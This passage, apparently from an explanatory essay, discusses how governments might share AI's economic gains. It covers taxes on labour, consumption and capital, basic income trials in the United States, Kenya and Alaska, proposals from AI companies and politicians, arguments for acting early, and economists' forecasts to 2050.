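Taxes on work can't fill the gap if labour's share of income becomes small. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a government can raise from them:

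Maximum revenue / output = labour share / (1 + e × labour share)

Here e measures how strongly people cut their hours when their pay after tax falls. If e is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46 percent of output when the labour share is 60 percent to 28 percent when the share is 32 percent, and to under 5 percent when the share is 5 percent. All American taxes together now raise about 25 percent of output.

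Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend that governments rely more on taxing consumption. Someone with $100 can spend it now or save it at 10 percent interest and spend $110 next year. With a 25 percent tax on spending, they can buy goods worth $80 now or $88 next year, so waiting still gets them 10 percent more. A 25 percent tax on interest would cut the reward for waiting to 7.5 percent.

A permanent 25 percent tax on consumption has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. The rich pay it when they spend their fortunes. But poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so the tax alone takes a larger share of it. The tax narrows income gaps only if the government returns enough of the money to poorer people, for example through a basic income.

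By the same reasoning, Korinek and Lockwood support a token tax on AI services that people buy for themselves, as with any other consumption, but not on AI that a business uses to make something else. Likewise, they would tax a household's robot cleaning service but not a factory's robots, at least while people still account for most consumption.

That would stop working if AI systems, or owners who already have all they want, reinvested nearly everything. Korinek and Lockwood model taxation in this case as a harvest, where taking more today leaves less to grow. In the simplest version, the best tax is about 4 percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to discount the future. The tax applies to the AI's capital as well as its earnings, so if the capital earns 20 percent a year, the tax equals nearly a quarter of the earnings.

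### Capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive global tax on capital. They accept that it would harm growth more than a capital tax does today, because in an economy with advanced AI, machines could make more machines without workers. If capital grows by 20 percent a year without the tax and 15 percent with it, after 20 years there will be less than half as much capital as there would have been without the tax. They think the slower growth is worth accepting to keep ownership from becoming ever more concentrated.

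Trammell and Patel want ordinary people to keep some of the capital itself, partly because owning it brings power. A flat tax on spending could keep paying everyone an income, but people who saved more and earned higher returns would still end up owning almost all the capital.

The tax would have to be global because owners can choose where to invest, and full automation would make it easier to move capital. An investor who puts all new investment in a low-tax country needs almost a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one if capital earns 5 percent a year, but less than a year if it earns 100 percent. A robot factory also wouldn't need to be near skilled workers, so a company could build it almost anywhere, perhaps even at sea or in space.

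International agreements would also become harder to enforce. Today's tax havens are small, and in 2010 the United States forced Swiss banks to report American customers by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to the banks. A haven that attracted most of the world's robots could become too powerful to threaten. Trammell and Patel hope AI will help countries monitor one another, but call that hope tenuous. Albrecht adds that even under a perfect agreement, owners could still escape the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

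Some taxes would avoid part of the problem. Land can't move, but natural resources earn so little of the world's income that even a 100 percent tax on them would fund a dividend of only about 5 in the example. Inheritance taxes look more promising. About half of what people leave behind is money they had kept in case they lived longer, so taxing it should do less to discourage saving than taxing living owners does.

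### Compensating workers who compete with AI

A government could also tax the workers who gain from AI. In Jackson and Kanik's wage model, builders' pay rises while the pay of workers whom AI can replace falls, and the tax on builders depends on what the government wants to achieve.

The table assumes that there are equal numbers of each kind of worker, that only builders can make AI, and that both kinds of work are equally important to the economy. Everyone earns 100 when firms begin to use AI.

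| AI productivity | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of substitutable workers before tax | 100 | 71 | 50 | 33 | 25 |
| Pay of builders before tax | 100 | 141 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| Tax on builders that keeps the others at 100 | 0% | 21% | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| Tax on builders that shares the gains equally | 0% | 25% | 38% | 44% | 47% |

If the government aims only to prevent losses, the tax rate rises at first and then falls, because builders' pay grows much faster than the cost of compensation. If it aims to share the gains equally, the rate keeps rising as the pre-tax pay gap widens. A government that promised only to prevent losses could therefore cut the tax rate while inequality was still growing.

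Taxing AI companies' profits instead works badly at first. If one company has a monopoly on AI, its early profits are tiny because it sells little and earns a small margin on each sale, but wages have already begun to fall. With the numbers in the table, a tax on all the monopolist's profits can't compensate workers until AI productivity reaches about 5.9. Until then, the government also has to tax builders. Jackson and Kanik would also tax the owners of other scarce inputs to AI, such as energy.

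A monopoly also leaves less to share, because it holds back the use of AI. Jackson and Kanik find that once the government compensates the workers AI can replace, builders are better off under competition than under monopoly.

These results assume that taxes and subsidies don't change how much people work. A builder who moved abroad or retired early would pay nothing, and a subsidized worker might choose to work less.

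### Trials of regular cash

Trials of basic income have tested whether people who receive money work less. OpenResearch, a non-profit partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ran the largest American trial. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 randomly chosen people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low household incomes, averaging about $30,000 a year.

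Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than the group that got $50, and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower, but the payments still left them nearly $10,000 a year better off. Recipients did not find better jobs. In a separate analysis, stress and hunger fell in the first year, but the improvement faded.

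The trial shows that $1,000 a month doesn't make most people stop working while jobs are available, but not what they would do if AI had taken those jobs. The trial's three years may also be too short for people to plan their lives around the money. The trial didn't test the taxes needed to fund such payments. Paying the same amount to every American adult would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, or about a tenth of national output. If capital income were 40 percent of national output, a 25 percent tax on it would raise that much, provided that investment didn't fall.

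Economists including Abhijit Banerjee and Tavneet Suri ran a trial in Kenya with the charity GiveDirectly, giving cash to whole villages. Adults in 44 villages were promised about 75 cents a day for 12 years. Adults in another 80 villages got the same daily amount for two years, and those in 71 others got about $500 at once. A further 100 villages received nothing.

After about two years, people in the villages that received money were working as much as people in the other villages, but more of them had moved from wage labour to their own businesses. The lump sums and the promise of 12 years of payments helped businesses more than the two-year payments did, perhaps because people can plan around a secure income. Many of those promised 12 years of payments pooled their money in savings clubs, whose members took turns receiving a larger sum.

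The Kenyan trial is better evidence than the American one about how a whole community responds, because neighbours all received money and could buy from one another. It suggests that sharing AI's gains with poor countries could help people there build businesses, at least while customers still want what those businesses sell. But foreign donors paid for the trial, so it did not test the hardest part of international redistribution, persuading rich countries to pay every year.

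### Alaska's dividend and Norway's fund

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents, including children, an equal yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a combination of similar states and found no fall in overall employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. The result may not apply to a full basic income, because the dividend is usually only $1,000 to $2,000 a year. Recipients' spending may also have created jobs, which would hide a small fall in the desire to work.

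The dividend also shows how politics can weaken a shared income. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap, and politicians have argued over its size every year since. The dividend was $1,000 in both 1982 and 2025, although prices more than tripled in between. Growiec and colleagues warn that a basic income which doesn't grow with the economy soon becomes irrelevant. Alaskans own no individual shares in the fund and benefit from it only through a payment that politicians set.

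Norway saves its oil money in a fund worth $2.1 trillion, which now gives the government more each year than oil profits do, according to The Fulcrum. The government's guideline is to spend about 3 percent of the fund a year, or roughly $11,000 for each Norwegian. It uses the money for public services and other spending rather than sending people cheques. The fund owns small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, which shows that a country can own a great deal of capital without running businesses.

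Norway's successful oil fund would be hard to copy with AI. Norway taxed oil profits at 78 percent, and companies paid because the oil was under Norwegian waters, whereas AI companies can move more easily. Norway also had about 30 years to build the fund and fewer than six million people to share it. With an annual payout of 3 percent, giving every American adult $1,000 a month would take a fund of about $107 trillion, nearly 60 percent of all household wealth in the United States.

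### What companies and politicians propose

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and faster support for people who lose their jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The paper also suggested higher taxes on top earners' capital gains and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers grants of up to $100,000 for work on them.

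The company has also discussed giving the US government up to 5 percent of its shares to start such a fund, but Free Press Journal reports that the terms were not final. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, that 5 percent would be worth about $147 per American, and a 3 percent annual payout would give each person about $4 a year. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the stake far too small to cover the damage if AI is as disruptive as the company expects.

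The same post calls the incentives perverse because a government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money whenever regulation lowered the company's value. This disincentive to regulate could be worth more to OpenAI than the shares it gave away. A broader fund would reduce the conflict of interest, and OpenAI suggests the fund invest in both AI companies and companies that use AI. That would also protect citizens if chip makers or other businesses ended up with most of the gains, as Growiec and colleagues expect.

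Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's June framework ties its proposals to the US unemployment rate, with responses for 5 percent, 10 percent and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. The rate was 4.3 percent at the time. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests a basic income, wealth funds or shared equity only at the last level, where the company says it is less certain of the right answers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would pay for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

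Waiting for unemployment to rise before acting spares people from paying for a disaster that may never happen, but it also means that AI companies and their investors pay nothing extra until then. Unemployment may also be the wrong signal. In Jackson and Kanik's model everyone always has a job, so an unemployment threshold would never trigger help, even for workers whose pay had halved. America's labour share reached a record low in 2026 without high unemployment. A threshold based on wages or the labour share would catch such changes, although changes unrelated to AI could also trigger it.

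A higher capital gains tax would spread the cost over everyone who sells shares or property at a profit, while a tax on AI companies would fall first on Anthropic and its rivals. Anthropic earlier listed taxes on automation as an option if many workers lost jobs or pay, but said the ideas on its list were not necessarily its own positions. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the company had no input into his paper with Lockwood, according to a Brookings note on the paper.

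Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own much more. His June 2026 bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares to a public fund (Fortune, 2026). An LPE Project essay by the people who proposed the idea says it would also give the public a voice inside the companies. If the companies were worth $3 trillion together, the fund could pay each American about $130 a year at a 3 percent payout, and more if their value grew.

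Korinek and Lockwood's model offers some support for a one-time tax. An unexpected tax that is never repeated can't discourage investment, because the investment has already been made. But they consider such a tax impractical, since investors may see it as expropriation and fear another. The Sanders plan would also leave out chip makers and other owners of physical capital, unless the fund later bought shares in them.

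These American plans would mainly benefit Americans. If a call-centre worker in Manila lost their job to American AI, the fund might receive higher dividends, but the worker would get nothing from it.

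## Surveys, forecasts and the case for acting early

Some writers think that if a government waited until AI had changed people's incomes before taxing whoever gained, it would be too late, because people who had lost their work would also have lost the power to demand a share. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) give the fullest versions of this argument.

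### Owning capital when work stops paying

Drago and Laine argue that it is hard today to turn money into results. An investor who wants a breakthrough has to find talented people, who are rare, hard to recognize and often unwilling to work for money alone. This lets people without capital become wealthier, since investors will pay a great deal for a stake in what a few able founders can do. If AI could do the same work, the investor could buy more copies of it instead. Whoever owned capital at that point could keep their lead, because nobody could overtake them by working. Trammell also expects inheritance to matter far more after full automation, according to the research organization Forethought.

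Drago and Laine doubt that governments would correct this later. They rely on Walter Scheidel's book *The Great Leveler*, which attributes the large past reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. But preventing a rise in inequality may be easier than reversing one. Without a catastrophe, Western Europe kept the income share of its richest 1 percent almost steady after 1980, while the American share doubled.

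Delay also makes public ownership more expensive. If AI companies' shares rise by 20 percent a year, a public fund that waits ten years will pay about six times as much for the same stake. A tax payable in shares avoids this problem, because the government can take 10 percent of a company whatever the share price. The public would miss ten years of dividends but could still become an owner, unless people had by then lost the political power to impose the tax.

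### Strikes, taxes and soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues think people are already at risk of losing that power. People influence companies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

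AI could weaken workers' bargaining power by making strikes less effective. Suppose a factory sells goods worth 100 a day and pays wages of 60, leaving 40 for the owners. A strike that stops production costs them 40 a day. If AI costing 20 a day could keep four fifths of production going, the owners would make 60 a day during the strike. That is more than they made before it, so they would have good reason not to settle or take the workers back.

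Until then, some workers may gain bargaining power, because when machines do most of a job, the few people who do the rest can stop all of it. American dockworkers won a 62 percent pay rise while ports were trying to automate. Unions might get more from negotiating now than later, when that power could collapse.

For governments, Drago and Laine draw an analogy with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or minerals. A state that taxes wages gains from educating its people, but one that taxes oil can neglect them and still pay its bills. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of public revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. They would see it as a warning if that share approached the 30 percent that Norway gets from oil, or Saudi Arabia's 75 percent.

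Kulveit and colleagues add that rulers have always needed people to enforce their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated weapons and surveillance would depend much less on their consent. Companies that profited from replacing workers could also spend some of that money to influence the law.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The assumption matters because, if early job losses led voters to restrict AI, progress could stall while people still had leverage. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies and countries would fear falling behind their rivals, which is plausible but doesn't show that restrictions would always fail.

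### Whether the vote is enough

People without jobs could still vote. Retired people already do well politically without working, since rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care. The comparison isn't perfect, because pensioners paid taxes earlier and most workers expect to become pensioners. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue, but expect them to matter less as politicians come to rely on AI to draft and interpret laws.

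Resource-rich countries provide some evidence, and their experiences differ widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute generosity like Oman's in autocracies to rulers' fear of revolt. If AI made revolts easy to prevent, that motive would weaken.

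Norway is the optimists' best example, because its voters have kept control of the oil money. Drago and Laine answer that Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. However, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian over the long run.

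This evidence weakens the prediction that democracies will abandon their citizens, but it supports strengthening institutions before the money arrives. The evidence is limited because Norway has never been able to do without working taxpayers. It still gets about 70 percent of its public revenue from sources other than oil.

Drago and Laine don't think good institutions would be enough. They also want companies to build AI that keeps people economically useful, as Acemoglu does, so that governments and employers still need them.

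### Reasons to wait

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, expect major changes in the American economy but call their nature, timing and size "highly uncertain". They examine scenarios with different combinations of faster productivity growth, more inequality, job losses and a larger share of income going to capital. A policy that suits one combination may be wrong for another. For example, faster growth with little job loss would bring in extra tax revenue, while a shift of income from wages to capital could shrink the main source of that revenue, taxes on wages.

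An early tax could also slow useful adoption or fall on the wrong source of income. A token tax, for example, would do little lasting good if most of the income ended up going to the owners of chips and robots. Albrecht's warning that capital taxes can lower wages applies most while production still depends on workers, as it does now.

Some measures are worth taking under most forecasts. In October 2026 the IMF's Georgieva told governments that "we cannot keep delaying necessary policy action", Fortune reports. Her list included regulating AI well, training workers and making it easier to start businesses. Governments can do all three without knowing what the labour share will be in 2050, though these measures would not give people a share of the capital.

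### A tax that starts automatically

A legislature could also pass a tax today that takes effect only if the labour share falls far enough. The United States already uses a similar mechanism for unemployment benefits, which last longer in a state when its unemployment rate passes a set level.

Suppose the law taxes capital income and pays everyone an equal dividend whenever the average labour share over the previous two years is below 50 percent. The total dividend is half the shortfall, so at an average labour share of 40 percent it equals 5 percent of output. The table assumes that output stays at $100,000 per person and that the tax doesn't change investment.

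| Labour share (two-year average) | 53% | 48% | 40% | 20% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wages per person | $53,000 | $48,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Dividend per person | $0 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $22,500 |
| Wages plus dividend | $53,000 | $49,000 | $45,000 | $35,000 | $27,500 |
| Tax rate on capital income | 0% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 18.8% | 23.7% |

The tax phases in gradually, so a small error in the statistics can't cause a large change in anyone's tax bill. If AI never lowers the labour share to the level that triggers the tax, nobody pays it.

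An unemployment threshold like Anthropic's would also miss people who give up looking for work, because they don't count as unemployed. In a Kent Clark Center survey of leading economists, Erik Hurst of the University of Chicago commented that technologies that displaced workers have historically reduced labour force participation instead of raising unemployment.

But when the tax starts would depend on how the law measures labour's share. In 2026 employees' pay fell just below half of gross domestic income, while labour's share of business output stayed above half. If the law used a single quarter's figure instead of an average, the tax would already have started under the first measure but not the second. Much of that year's fall came from prices rising faster than pay, so a tax meant to respond to automation would have started partly because of inflation.

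Averaging over two years makes false alarms less likely but delays the response. If the labour share fell by 10 points a year, the average would be 10 points too high, and payments would start only when the true figure had reached 40 percent. The law could also discourage some investment before it took effect, because a company deciding whether to build a data centre that will last 20 years has to consider taxes that might begin in year five.

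The greatest weakness is that a later legislature can repeal the law. Alaska's politicians have repeatedly paid smaller oil dividends than the original formula would have required. A threshold deals well with uncertainty about the economy, but if Drago and Laine are right, the people who need the dividend will have the least influence just when it is due. Giving people their own shares in advance would protect them better, because taking property away is usually harder than cancelling a payment that hasn't begun.

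### What economists expect by 2050

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey on these questions. It reports forecasts for the United States, collected between October 2025 and February 2026, from 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Trammell is a co-author.

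Participants gave overall forecasts, then forecasts for a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. The table shows their median forecasts.

| | Recent figure | 2030 | 2030, rapid AI | 2050 | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
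| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Economists expect AI to make most people richer and the country less equal. They forecast that rapid progress would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be, but raise the typical household's income by only 7 percent. They expect unemployment of only 6 percent in that case, because many people would have left the labour force.

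The other groups mostly agree on the direction. In the rapid scenario, people working in AI expect a labour share of 40 percent by 2050, and superforecasters expect the richest tenth to hold only 75 percent of wealth. None of these medians is close to Trammell's prediction that the labour share will approach zero. But the economists were very unsure, and their typical range for participation in the rapid scenario ran from 45.5 to 61 percent.

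The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, explains why economists expect such capable AI to have only modest effects. Many pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

The economists who took part may not be typical. The researchers invited thousands of experts, but few finished the survey, which took about eight hours. The researchers had classed only two of the 69 economists as well known, although weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the results.

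By mid-2026, the labour share may already have fallen further than the surveyed economists expected it to by 2030. This depends on whether the survey's measure is comparable with the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 52.8 percent. AI probably explains little of the fall.

Karger and colleagues also found that economists disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Watching AI improve won't settle that disagreement, so governments that want better information before acting would have to wait for the economic effects themselves.

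Hilary Hoynes of the University of California, Berkeley, told the Kent Clark Center that she was more confident of a rise in inequality than of a rise in unemployment. Acemoglu repeated that the effect on unemployment depends on what AI companies choose to build.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

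Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 it had solved 94 percent. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solved a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

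Forecasts for shorter periods have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that the median forecast for AI's FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters underestimated AI's score on a hacking test by 20 points.

Todd also found that most people had been right not to expect large effects on economic output or employment by now. So economists may have given the rapid scenario too low a probability but still be right about how slowly the economy responds. That slow response gives governments time to act, but it also makes stable employment figures a poor guide to how capable AI has become.

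### What the public wants and what governments have done

Just Capital, a research organization that surveys the public and business leaders, found that the share of Americans expecting AI to help economic growth rose from 47 percent in autumn 2025 to 59 percent in summer 2026. Concern about large-scale job losses did not fall. Among corporate leaders, the share expecting such losses within two or three years rose from 13 to 22 percent between spring and summer 2026. Only 17 percent of corporate leaders were willing to spend more than 5 percent of their AI investment on supporting displaced workers, up from 9 percent the previous autumn.

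Attitudes to AI vary widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. The question was about AI in general, so the answers don't show how many people expect AI to increase inequality or want governments to redistribute the gains.

Karger and colleagues did ask about remedies, though only in the United States. The table shows the share of economists and of the public who supported each remedy.

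| | Economists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Paid retraining for displaced workers | 72% | 79% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62% | 64% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | 37% | 48% |
| A guaranteed government job | 14% | 57% |

The basic income came with a 15 percent tax on goods and services, and economists expected it to reduce labour force participation by 2 percentage points. Participants said what they would support given their overall expectations, so economists might favour stronger measures if they thought rapid progress was likely. Some wrote that retraining might not keep up with automation if progress were rapid.

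Economists thought Congress was unlikely to act soon. Their median estimate of the chance that it would enact a retraining programme of this kind by the end of 2026 was 10 percent, and for a basic income or a job guarantee it was below 1 percent.

Legislatures have so far done much less than the boldest proposals would require. The European Parliament rejected a call for a robot tax in 2017. That year, South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation. Some commentators called this the first robot tax, although it introduced no new tax.

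An American law of July 2025 comes closer to universal basic capital, though AI was not the reason for it. For each American child born from 2025 to 2028, the government puts $1,000 into an account invested in funds that own shares in American companies. At a return of 6 percent a year after inflation, the $1,000 would grow to about $2,850 by the child's 18th birthday. But families can add up to $5,000 a year, and a child whose parents always did so would have about $157,000. The accounts could therefore widen the gap between children from rich and poor families. The law also lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits immediately, which makes it cheaper to replace workers with machines.
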